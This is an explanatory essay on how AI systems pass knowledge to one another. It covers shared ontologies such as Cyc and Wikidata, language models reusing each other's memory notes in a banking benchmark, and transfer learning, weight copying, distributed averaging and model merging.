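Ontolingua, a system developed at Stanford, let people write ontologies in a form based on KIF and translate them for use in other systems. But the language was more expressive than most programs could handle. *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse* notes that Ontolingua had no reasoning program of its own that could draw every valid conclusion from an ontology's statements in a reasonable time. For logic this expressive, no program can always determine whether a given statement follows. To use an ontology, a team therefore had to rewrite it in a less expressive language that its own software could reason with.

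Sharing a common language also doesn't guarantee that two groups can combine their work. Both may write correct KIF but use the same terms differently. For example, a program can infer from a KIF statement that anything labeled "mammal" is also labeled "has-lungs", but it can't determine whether the people who wrote the statement counted humans as mammals or put them in a separate category.

### What it took to reuse Cyc's terms

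From 1997 to 1999, the US defence research agency DARPA funded the High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which aimed to make large knowledge bases much quicker to build, partly by starting from existing ones. In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) studied how much existing knowledge the developers reused in the first year. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much developers used what they had.

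A second study, *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000), describes how a team at the research institute SRI International spent two years building a knowledge base. It had to answer questions an analyst might ask in an international crisis, such as what risks Iran could expect if it attacked targets in Saudi Arabia. The organisers generated the test questions from templates, and the developers hadn't seen them in advance. The team started with about 3,000 very general terms from Cyc.

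Translating these terms into the team's own notation was easy and took a small fraction of the time. Much of the work was matching names, such as Cyc's "genls" to "subclass-of". The engineers then had to understand what they had imported, so they explored it with a graphical browser and relied on Cyc's extensive documentation, including glossaries arranged by subject.

The team also had to decide how much of the ontology to use. In the second year, a person had to choose the terms the project needed. A procedure then added the broader categories those terms belong to and the categories their definitions mention, repeating this until it found nothing new. The result preserves every conclusion about the chosen terms that the full ontology would allow, and the team left out the rest.

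Some of what remained didn't suit the team's reasoning program. Cyc treated "mother" as a relation, which can hold between any number of pairs. The team converted it into a function, which gives exactly one answer for each person. The statement that Sue is John's mother then becomes an equation, sue = mother(john), and the program can replace one side with the other in a proof. Both forms express the same fact, but the best choice depends on how the receiving program reasons, as the interaction problem suggests.

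The last task was to combine the result with knowledge bases from two groups at Stanford. One of those groups and SRI had both described situations in which somebody supports an action such as a terrorist attack, but they represented the support differently. One representation treated supporting a terrorist attack as a kind of event, and the other gave every action a "supports" slot that could hold a terrorist attack. No program could simply merge the two, so the groups met and chose the slot. They had worked in the same project with the same syntax and much the same starting terms, so groups without that shared background could expect more disagreements of this kind.

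In the first year the SRI team had kept only the names of Cyc's terms and their English descriptions, and had left out the formal relations between the terms. Yudkowsky's test, which replaces the English names with random strings, would have destroyed more or less the part they kept. The engineers evidently found that part useful because they could read the English, though their programs couldn't.

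### Wikidata

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that started in 2012, is the most successful shared knowledge base and is much less ambitious than Cyc. It holds simple statements about more than 100 million people, places, works and other things. Volunteers and automated programs write the statements, and anyone may reuse them for any purpose. Each thing and each property has a code, so the statement that Paris is the capital of France links Q142 (France), P36 (capital) and Q90 (Paris). Wikipedia uses such statements to fill in the fact boxes beside many of its articles, and search engines and voice assistants use them too.

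Wikidata largely avoids the interaction problem because it stores facts such as dates of birth and the capitals of countries. These mean nearly the same thing to a quiz program as to a travel site, and using them doesn't commit either one to a theory of the world. Wikidata's identifying numbers also remove most of the confusion over names, since Paris, Texas has a different number from Paris, France. The problem returns with more abstract statements, because editors disagree about what is a kind of what, and a program that reasons over those categories inherits the disagreements.

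Wikidata, however, is weak evidence for the transfer of learned knowledge. It contains few general rules and almost nothing about how to do things. Most of its facts come from reference works, catalogues and other databases, so no AI system had to learn them first. In the 2008 argument's terms, Wikidata is closer to a database of past chess games than to a chess player's skill.

### Notes that one language model writes for another

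Like the SRI engineers, a language model can read English, so nobody has to convert a note into formal logic first. Developers now give these models skill files and memory stores. A skill file explains how to do a certain kind of job and sometimes includes small programs. A memory store is a searchable collection of notes that models add to as they work. Another model can use either one without any change to its weights.

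In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether one model's notes help another. They work for The Memory Company and tested its memory system, Spark. They used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents (language models that can use software tools). In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model. It must find the bank's rules among roughly 700 policy documents and make the right changes in the bank's database. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct state.

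The two agents were Mistral Large, an open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which is far better at these tasks. Each started with an empty store of rules and attempted every task four times. After each conversation, the model was told whether it had succeeded and, if it had failed, the correct sequence of actions. It then wrote a rule that paired a situation with an action. A rule might read "WHEN a frequent traveller wants the most cash back and refuses to pay an annual fee, THEN apply for this card". On later attempts, the model could search its store for rules that fitted the conversation.

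Over all four attempts, Mistral solved 17.0% of tasks with its own rules and 6.4% without any. Sonnet solved 39.7% with rules and 24.8% without. The agents without rules could search the same policy documents, so these gains came on top of ordinary document search.

Tablan and colleagues then froze both stores and swapped them. Each model attempted all the tasks four more times, reading the other model's rules but writing none of its own.

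| Reader | Tasks solved without rules | With the other model's rules | With its own rules, fourth attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 49.5% |

Mistral gained 22.4 percentage points from Sonnet's notes (95% interval 16.0 to 28.9), and Sonnet, the stronger model, gained 6.6 points from Mistral's (95% interval 1.8 to 11.9). Tablan and colleagues stress that Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than it had while building its own store, when it averaged 17.0%. But its own store started empty, so the fourth attempt, when the store was nearly complete, is a fairer comparison. Measured against that attempt, the advantage of Sonnet's notes falls to about five points.

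To compare the two directions, the researchers looked only at tasks that the model reading the rules had never solved without them, but that the model writing the rules had solved at least once while building its store. There were 49 such tasks with Mistral as the reader and 7 with Sonnet as the reader. Using the other model's rules, Mistral succeeded in 31.1% of its attempts at these tasks and Sonnet in 32.1%. On this measure, rules seem to work about equally well whichever model wrote them, and Mistral gained more overall because there were more tasks that only Sonnet had solved.

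The figure for Sonnet is very uncertain, with an interval from 5.0% to 62.5%, and Tablan and colleagues treat it only as a sign of the direction. It is based on little data. Sonnet succeeded in nine of 28 attempts, and four of those successes were on the same task.

Both figures are probably also a little too high because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Four failures in a row don't prove that a model can't solve a task. If it solves a task 15% of the time, it will still fail four times in a row about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52), and a later success may then look like an effect of the rules when it is only luck. The gains over all 97 tasks don't have this problem.

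Both models also still solved most of the tasks they had solved without rules. Mistral had solved 13 tasks at least once without rules, and it solved 12 of those again with Sonnet's rules. With Mistral's rules, Sonnet solved 14 tasks it had never solved before but failed every time on 8 of the 40 it had solved before. Sonnet had solved six of those eight only once, so chance could explain most of the losses. One loss looks more serious, because Sonnet had solved that task three times out of four without rules and never solved it with them.

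### Whose knowledge the rules contained

Much of the knowledge the two models passed to each other came from the benchmark rather than from their own discoveries. Mistral failed at least once on 94 of the 97 tasks, so it received the correct solution to nearly all of them. It was instructed to copy the correct actions word for word into the rule, and the software rejected rules that left out a decisive value. Mistral mainly contributed the WHEN part, which describes the situation in which the actions apply.

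That part may matter a lot. Mistral's store contained the correct actions for nearly every task, yet Sonnet solved only 31.4% of tasks with it, compared with 49.5% on its fourth attempt with its own store. Sonnet may have described the situations better, or a model may be better at finding and applying notes in its own words. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The researchers also did not swap stores that a model had built without seeing the answers. Swapping those would come much closer to passing on what one model had found out for itself. When Mistral was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 10.3%. In that condition, it could record only what to avoid after a failure, but once it had solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time.

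Tablan and colleagues raise the objection that the stores may just hold answers to tasks that the models meet again. They reply that each conversation with the simulated customer is different, that a rule helps only if the model recognises the situation, and that the rules worked for a second model. The last argument is weak, since a second model can read a stored answer as easily as the first. The models that read the rules faced the same 97 tasks as the models that wrote them, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the rules on new kinds of task. They also ran each condition only once. The result is good evidence that a model can use another model's written solutions to recurring problems, which would be valuable to a bank, but weaker evidence that models can exchange skills more broadly.

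As Tablan and colleagues summarise it, *MemCollab* (2026) found that a model given another model's memory without any adjustment can do worse than it does with no memory at all, because the notes mix knowledge of the task with shortcuts that suit the model that wrote them. *MemCollab* addressed this by comparing the work of different models and storing only what held for all of them. *Trace2Skill* (2026) and *SkillOpt* (2026) report that skill documents refined with one model kept some of their value for others. Notes can also lose information before they are shared. Zahn and Chana (2026) found that a system lost 60% of the facts in its notes when it compressed them to save space, and that some of the restrictions on its behaviour disappeared without warning.

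### Why text travels further than formal rules, and where it stops

Magnini and colleagues describe what a system could do with a formal rule it receives from another system. If both systems share all the rule's terms, it can use the rule as it stands. Otherwise it can look for a mapping between the terms, drop the conditions it has no term for, or ignore the rule. Dropping conditions is risky. If a system that doesn't record age drops the condition "under eight" from MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the rule bans the drug for everyone.

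A language model that reads "don't give tetracycline to children under eight" can apply it to a message that mentions "my daughter, who has just started school", because it learned in training roughly how old children are when they start school. It has probably also read that tetracycline can stain children's teeth, so it can supply the reason missing from MYCIN's rule. The note can be short because the model already has most of the knowledge needed to use it.

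The rules in Spark leave out reasons, much as MYCIN's did. When the conversation contained no evidence for a reason, the model was instructed to write that the reason was undocumented. This did less harm than in GUIDON because the reader could often fill the gap, but a model can't guess the reasons behind a bank's private policies from general knowledge. It may then apply a rule to a case that only looks similar. Tablan and colleagues anticipated this problem. When two similar situations called for different actions, they required the model to write one rule with two branches and state what the customer does differently in each. Some of the extra conditions in MYCIN's rules served the same purpose.

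Plain text also lacks the main advantage of formal logic, which is that every correct program draws the same conclusions from the same statements. Two models may interpret the same sentence differently, and so may one model on two occasions. A shared store also needs protection against bad notes. Spark filters out malicious and low-value contributions and ranks notes partly by whether earlier readers found them useful. However, the experiment gave the models perfectly reliable feedback, which a real shared store wouldn't have.

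The larger limit is that many abilities can't be put into words. Nobody could write notes that would let a program without vision recognise pedestrians, although a network with fewer than a million weights can learn to do it. The network's knowledge is in how it combines thousands of small visual cues, most of which have no names. Extracting formal rules from one network and injecting them into another would run into the same difficulty. Magnini and colleagues proposed a cycle in which systems repeatedly train, extract rules, correct them and inject them again, but they had not yet tested it and noted that working software for extracting or injecting rules was rare.

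Even when words can convey the knowledge, a model has to find the right note and read it again each time, unless developers train it on the text. The model also has to be able to do what the note describes. Tablan and colleagues report that the best models solved only about 40% of the tasks in the banking benchmark, even when they were given the documents they needed.

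## Copying a trained network and training it further

A copy of a network's weights passes on everything the network has learned, including abilities that nobody can describe or has noticed, whereas notes can pass on only what a model can put into words. The copy does the same calculations as the original, so it produces the same outputs, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness in choosing words. We therefore know without testing that its fidelity is 100% on every task. Its weakness, as in the hospital example, is retention.

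### What a copy costs

Kimi K2, a popular open-weight model, has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one unit of text (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). At two bytes per weight, the file takes up two terabytes. A gigabit-per-second connection can download it in about four and a half hours.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per unit of text, two to run the network and four to calculate how to adjust it. Training a network like this on ten trillion units of text would then take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, that is roughly 1.3 million GPU-hours.

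*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports the actual training compute for a smaller network, OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions. Its roughly 159 million weights would fill about 640 megabytes at four bytes each, which an ordinary home connection can copy in about a minute. Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a million billion operations per second.

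Running a copy can cost far more than making it. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. That expense may be why most people copy much smaller models. Longpre and colleagues found that models downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had a mean size of about 20 billion weights but a median of 406 million.

Many people also download versions that others have shrunk by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would cut Kimi K2's file to half a terabyte. Three groups that mostly repackage models in such ways accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Rounding the weights changes the outputs a little, so somebody has to test the quantized copy again.

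### Starting from another network's weights

A copy becomes more useful if its new owner can train it to do something else. Supporters of symbolic AI often claimed that symbols make it easy for one system to pass what it has learned to another. In *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, Pratt, Mostow and Kamm (1991) wanted to give networks the same advantage. Because a network's knowledge may be hard to express in symbols, they transferred the weights instead. They trained small networks on parts of a speech-recognition task, then used those weights to start training a larger network on the whole task. On two such tasks, this was up to ten times faster than starting from random weights.

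In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt reported that simply copying all the weights from a related task and continuing training often produced a worse network than starting from random weights.

Each hidden unit in Pratt's networks in effect drew a line through the data and responded according to which side an example fell on. Some lines from the old task were in the wrong place for the new one and had to move. But the training rule multiplies every change by y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output, between 0 and 1. This factor is 0.25 for an output of 0.5 but about 0.01 for an output of 0.99, so the line moves about 25 times more slowly in the second case. Training tends to produce large weights, which push outputs toward 0 or 1. In one small example, a copied network needed about 3,100 passes through the data, while one that started from random weights needed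 about 600.

To address this, she scored each line by how well it separated the new examples, then kept the weights large for the useful lines and shrank them for the rest. The same example then took 390 passes. She tried the method on seven tasks, such as moving from women's vowels to men's and from Hungarian heart patients to Swiss ones, and ran each way of starting 100 times per task. Networks learned faster with this method than from a random start on six tasks and equally fast on the other. Both ways of starting led to the same final accuracy.

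### Which layers transfer

By 2014, researchers in image recognition routinely reused trained networks. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how well this worked layer by layer. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B, starting from random weights. They repeated this with each number of copied layers from one to seven.

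A network trained only on B got 62.5% of its answers right. With one or two layers copied from A, the new network did almost exactly as well. With three layers it did slightly worse, and with four or more the drop in accuracy was clearer.

Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control in which the copied layers came from a network trained on B itself. Although these layers were suited to B, accuracy still fell when the researchers froze three to six of them, with the largest drops at four and five. Neighboring layers in the middle of the network had evidently adapted to each other during training, and training new layers on top of the frozen ones didn't restore that fit. Splitting the network therefore caused part of the drop in accuracy when middle layers were transferred from A to B. When six or seven layers were transferred, most of the drop came from features that were too specific to A.

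When the researchers let the copied layers train as well, the losses disappeared and the networks did better than those trained on B alone. Accuracy rose by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with at least five copied layers. The control networks trained for just as long without a similar gain, so the benefit seems to have come from what the copied layers had learned from A. Each result took 9.5 days on one GPU, so the researchers ran few repetitions per layer.

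Copying weights without rescaling them helped these networks, although it had hurt Pratt's. One likely reason is their rectified units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Large weights don't slow learning in these units the way Pratt described. The two halves of ImageNet were also very similar, since a random split puts some kinds of cat in each. When one half held man-made things and the other natural things, the copied layers transferred less well.

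*Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, reports that the finding that copying more layers gives better results strongly influenced later practice. But it also cites experiments with deeper networks and less closely related images, where replacing several layers or whole blocks with random weights improved results on some of the new tasks. How much of a network to keep depends on how close the new task is to the old one.

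### Growing a network without losing what it knows

Copied weights fit only a network of the same shape, and developers often want a bigger one. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) showed how to enlarge a network without changing what it computes. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 6 and the next layer multiplies that by a weight of 4, for a contribution of 24. To widen the layer, developers add a second unit with the same incoming weights, so it also outputs 6, and give each unit an outgoing weight of 2. Together the two units contribute 12 + 12 = 24, so later layers compute the same values as before.

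If the two units stayed identical, training would usually change them in the same way and the extra one would be wasted. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copies. To make a network deeper, they insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged. This works with rectified units, whose outputs are never negative, but not with some other units, such as S-shaped ones whose output lies between 0 and 1.

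They tested widening on an image network in which most layers had 30% of the usual number of weights. After they widened it to full size, it reached the same accuracy as a full-size network trained from scratch, but sooner.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more general method, in which the new network learned to predict the old one's internal activity as it trained. This could have transferred knowledge between networks of any two designs, but they found no worthwhile gain in training speed. Their successful methods require the new network to contain the old one, so they can't transfer knowledge into a network that somebody else designed.

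OpenAI's Dota 2 team needed something similar because the game, the network's inputs and sometimes its design kept changing. They called their methods "surgery". For instance, they could give the network a new kind of information about the game and continue training from the old weights. If the weights applied to a new input start at zero, the network ignores that input at first and can learn to use it with further training. The team performed more than twenty surgeries over ten months, including one that adapted the network to a new version of the game eight days before it played the world champions.

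Afterward the team trained a second network, called Rerun, from random weights, using only the final design and the final version of the game. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of what the original had used. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

Whether surgery saved anything depends on the alternative:

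| Alternative to surgery | Cost of the alternative, petaflop/s-days | Saving from surgery (actual cost: 770) |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting after each of about 20 changes | 3,000 | 0.74 |
| One run with the final design | 150 | −4.1 |

The top row makes surgery look better than it was, as Berner and colleagues recognize, because a team that had to restart every time would have made fewer changes. The bottom row makes it look worse, because nobody knew the final design until the team had learned from the long run what worked. Rerun, which became the stronger player, reused its predecessor's code, settings and choice of what to reward. In the terms of the 2008 debate, the team kept its insights and discarded the cognitive content.

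The original network's skill had levelled off below the level Rerun reached. Berner and colleagues don't establish why, and they leave to future work the problem of training a network for a long time without lowering its final performance. This is one comparison in one game, but it suggests that starting from old weights can limit a network's final skill as well as speed up its early training.

### Families built on open weights

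Once somebody has fine-tuned a copy, others can copy the result and fine-tune it again. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the resulting model tree. The root is a model trained from scratch, and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights it started from.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced such families through the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 descendants over several generations. Of the eighteen models made directly from it, five were fine-tuned and thirteen were only quantized. All the later generations descend from two of the five fine-tuned models.

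Such families are common. Laufer and colleagues could compare the licenses of parent and child models in about 320,000 cases. The number of models built on other people's weights is probably higher, because the records include only what developers chose to document. But many of these models, such as the quantized versions of Granite, contain little new learning.

Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues measured how much training this reuse saved. As a rough estimate for a single case, a developer who fine-tunes a model on 100 million units of text, when the original training used ten trillion, does one hundred-thousandth of the work, a saving of 99.999 percent. That figure assumes the developer would otherwise have trained the same large model. A shop that only wants to sort customer reviews into praise and complaints could train a small network instead, so it would save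 much less by starting from a large one. The saving is greatest for those who need broad abilities, such as following instructions in ordinary language, which they could never afford to train from scratch.

These families supply the off-the-shelf content that Yudkowsky found missing in 2008, though not quite in the form he imagined. He pictured developers plugging learned content into systems of their own design. Today's developers take the whole network, content included, and build around it, so someone with a different design would have to abandon that design to benefit. This doesn't address his doubts about moving content between different designs.

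### What descendants inherit and what they miss

A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's architecture, tokenizer and faults. If the tokenizer cuts Thai words into many small pieces, for example, every copy that keeps it will need more steps than necessary to process Thai. A developer can replace the tokenizer, but must then retrain at least the weights that convert its token numbers into vectors.

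Fine-tuning on one subject barely affects unrelated ones, so false beliefs and bad habits can persist along with knowledge. Users may also have trouble finding out about these faults. Laufer and colleagues found that the page describing a derived model is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that roughly 30% of derived models' pages contain phrases such as "automatically generated".

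Developers also list fewer languages for derived models than for their parent models, and the lists tend to shift toward only English. Fine-tuning in English may have damaged the models' abilities in other languages, or developers may just have stopped listing languages they hadn't tested. Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of the models, not their abilities, so their data don't show which explanation is correct.

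When a company fixes or improves its model and releases new weights, the thousands of copies that people have already fine-tuned don't change, whereas a correction to a Wikidata entry reaches every program that consults it. The owners of those copies can repeat the fine-tuning on the new version if they still have the data. What a copy learns also doesn't reach the original or other copies unless somebody combines their weights.

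### Why developers start again

Every family of models starts with a network trained from scratch, and developers keep training new ones. Berner and colleagues call training from scratch the "safe and common response" when a network's design or task changes, because choosing which old weights to keep is difficult and makes results harder to reproduce. Companies change the size, architecture and tokenizer of their models between generations, and with each change, fewer of the old weights fit the new model. Methods like Net2Net can help when a network only grows, but they offer little when its designers have replaced one kind of layer with another.

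The financial saving from reusing old weights can also be small. Even if every operation spent on the old model were one that the new model didn't need, the fraction saved would be at most the old model's training computation divided by the new one's. At the 2012–2020 pace of a doubling every six months, a model two years newer used sixteen times as much computation as its predecessor, so starting from the old weights could have saved at most about 6%. That is hardly worth having if the old weights might also lower the new model's final performance, as they may have done for OpenAI Five.

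For someone who fine-tunes a finished model, the same fraction is close to 1, because nearly all the training is already in the copy. Both practices can therefore be sensible. Companies restart when they are about to spend many times what the old model cost, and they reuse weights when the extra training is small. Most of these companies reuse weights when they turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Restarting could become less common if spending on training grew more slowly. If a new generation used only twice the computation of the last, old weights could save up to half of it.

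Developers of the most advanced models seldom explain in detail which weights a new generation started from, so there is little public evidence about these models. The pattern is clearer in open-weight models. Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families on Hugging Face and found S-shaped curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Longpre and colleagues note that a better or more efficient model is typically available well within a year. Developers who switch to it can reuse their data and repeat their fine-tuning, but they leave behind the weights they trained on the old model.

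## Averaging the weights of networks trained apart

Averaging weights is the most efficient way to pool what separate copies of a network have learned. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton argues that this gives digital systems a large advantage over people. He describes thousands of identical agents that each study a different dataset and then average the changes to their weights, so every agent gains from all the data. Brains can't do this, because what a brain has learned works only in that brain. People have to learn from each other by imitation, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

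CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a second-hand summary of a talk, puts his figure for a sentence at about 100 bits. By these figures, one exchange of weights carries about as much information as ten billion sentences.

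But these are the sizes of messages, and a recipient can learn very little from a long message. A file of weights is the same size whether or not the network has learned anything since the last exchange. Two copies of a network trained on the same book in the same order would send each other a trillion bits and gain nothing. A sentence such as "the bridge is closed" can be short because the reader already knows about bridges and roads.

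### Copies that average as they train

Hinton's description fits the normal way of training a large model. The developer puts an identical copy of the network on each of many groups of processors. Each copy processes its own batch of text and calculates a change to every weight. The system averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies before they process more text. With two copies, if the calculated changes to a weight are an increase of 0.02 and a decrease of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.005 in both. The copies are identical after every step, so in effect one network is processing a very large batch, and no copy develops its own way of storing what it learns.

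Averaging at every step needs very fast connections, so developers usually keep the processors in one place. Federated learning was an early alternative. It trains on data that must stay on many separate phones or other devices because of privacy or bandwidth. Each device takes several training steps on its own data before a server averages the results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that with only one step between averages, the method is equivalent to ordinary synchronised training.

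Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, applied the idea to language models, with much longer gaps between averages. They started eight workers from the same partly trained network of 150 million weights and gave each a different part of a large collection of web text. In each of 128 rounds, the workers trained for 500 steps and then sent back how far every weight had moved. The system averaged these movements, updated the shared network and sent the result to all eight workers.

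They measured the results in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next units of text the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training | Text read | Time taken | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, averaging every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, averaging every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

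The workers that averaged every 500 steps did slightly better than those that averaged at every step, and they sent 500 times less data. Whether each worker trained on its own topics or on a random share of the text made little difference. The averaging method mattered more. The successful version kept some momentum from earlier rounds when it updated the shared network, while the plain average used in classical federated learning did poorly.

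These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many of the exchanged bits carry knowledge. Between averages, each worker trained on about 262 million units of text (500 steps of 512 passages, each 1,024 units long). At a perplexity of 15, a unit contains about 3.9 bits that the model couldn't predict, so the text held about 1 billion bits of new information. At 32 bits per weight, each worker's report was 4.8 billion bits long. A worker that averaged at every step would have sent 500 reports for the same amount of text, or 2.4 trillion bits, with no better result.

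So the number of bits sent can be more than two thousand times what there was to learn. Much of that billion bits is also chance detail, such as which name appears in a news story. A weaker form of Hinton's point still holds. A sentence of 25 units at 3.9 bits each contains about 100 bits, and one round of averaging can pass on some of what a worker got from about ten million such sentences, which is faster than any person can teach. But how much the copies can share is limited by what they have read, not by how many connections they have.

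Adding more copies also helped less and less. Perplexity was 15.02 with eight copies and 14.96 with 64, even though the 64 copies read eight times as much text. The network had 150 million weights and may have been too small to learn more, so a larger one might gain more from the extra copies. Still, a forecast that multiplies one copy's learning by the number of copies needs some evidence that the gains continue.

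### Training across distant sites

Averaging the weights only rarely makes it possible to train one model in several places. Senghaas (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that collaborators around the world trained with DiLoCo. He judged, though, that such projects couldn't yet match the scale or efficiency of training in one place.

The strongest recent results come from Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which no longer requires all the workers to stop and average together. Each worker sends its weights in 24 pieces, one per step, to a central program that merges whatever has arrived. If some processors break down, only their own group stops.

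A network of 5 billion weights, trained with the new method on a trillion units of text, averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests and 58.8 on a set of vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The two methods also performed about equally at 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the new method kept 88% of the machines' time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could adjust to failures.

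Merging from too few workers at a time hurt performance. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the central program merged as soon as any one worker had reported. Waiting briefly so that more workers could report brought the score back to 37.0.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per weight, sending one full copy at those speeds takes about 40 to 100 seconds. That is far too slow to do at every training step, but the sites can easily spread each transfer over many steps.

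Researchers disagree somewhat about whether averaging less often makes the result worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* starts from the view that it reduces communication but produces a worse average. The original DiLoCo experiments partly support this, since averaging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity 2.9% higher than averaging every 50. A developer with chips in several cities may accept that increase in order to send less data between them.

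Each of these projects had one plan, one design and one set of starting weights. They resemble the case for which Yudkowsky made an exception in 2008, where AIs have the same code lineage and their designers built them to share. Their approach doesn't help two projects that have already trained their networks separately.

### Task vectors

Merging combines the copies once, after they have finished training separately, perhaps under different owners. Douillard and colleagues note that their method becomes a form of merging if the workers average their weights only at the end of training, which they describe as suboptimal.

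Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the standard account of how it works. They call the change that fine-tuning makes to a network's weights a task vector. If the network that all the copies started from is the ancestor, the rule for merging is:

new weights = ancestor + (scale₁ × task vector₁) + (scale₂ × task vector₂) + …

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 after fine-tuning on traffic signs and 0.47 after fine-tuning on satellite photographs. The task vectors contain +0.06 and −0.03 for this weight. With both scales at 1, the merged weight is 0.53. With both at one half, it is 0.515, the plain average of the two fine-tuned values. In practice, people try several scales and keep the one that does best on examples set aside for testing them.

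An earlier use of averaging involved only one skill. Developers often fine-tune a network many times with different settings and keep only the best version. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the versions' weights instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network that learned from images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet. The best single version got 80.38% of the answers right, and the average of all 72 got 79.97%. They then made a "greedy soup" by starting with the best version and adding the others one at a time, keeping each only if the average did no worse on held-out images. This reached 81.03%, and it raised the average score on five sets of unusual images from 47.83% to 50.75%.

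With a larger network, the same method reached 90.94% accuracy, just above the previous record of 90.88%. But all the averaged versions had learned the same task from the same pictures. Averaging them is useful for improving performance on that task, but a hospital whose network can't read handwriting needs to add a skill the network lacks.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs, house numbers and types of land in satellite photographs, and then merged the resulting networks. Networks merged from two of these kept 98.9% of the separate networks' accuracy on average. The best merger of all eight kept 91.2%.

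They also tried something close to the trade in learned content that Yudkowsky hadn't found in 2008. They fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on four text-classification tasks, then searched Hugging Face and found 427 models by other people with compatible weights. For each task they added the one task vector from these models that helped most on held-out data. The average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6, but there wasn't much left to gain because the T5 models had already trained on data for their tasks.

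Task vectors can also help when labelled data is missing. Suppose a developer has Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. The developer can estimate the missing Yelp vector by taking the Amazon vector for classifying reviews, adding the vector for Yelp text and subtracting the vector for Amazon text. With the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews raised it to 91.1%, about twice the gain. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) treats such analogies as a way to build a vector for a task that none of the source models had trained on.

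### Merging language models

Results for language models were less encouraging. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained a seed model on eight kinds of text, including web pages and US court opinions. They then made eight copies and trained each independently on one kind of text. In the largest version, each network had 1.3 billion weights, and the copies trained apart for the second half of the run.

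| What they tested | Average perplexity on the eight kinds of text |
|---|---|
| One network trained on everything, same number of updates | 14.2 |
| Plain average of the eight specialists | 18.0 |
| Best-matching specialist for each kind of text | 13.8 |
| Average weighted towards the relevant specialists | 13.4 |
| All eight specialists running together | 13.0 |

The weighted average beat ordinary training and ran as a single network, but Li and colleagues chose the weighting separately for each kind of text, so there were eight different averages. Only the plain average combined all eight specialists into one fixed network, and it did clearly worse than training one network on everything. The specialists working together did best, but that isn't a transfer by the test used here, because they can't run with the sources switched off.

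*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) puts the specialists' MLP blocks side by side in one larger network, averages the other weights and then trains the whole network further. The MLP blocks seem to hold much of a language model's factual knowledge, so averaging them would probably do the most harm. The drawbacks of this method are a bigger network and another round of training.

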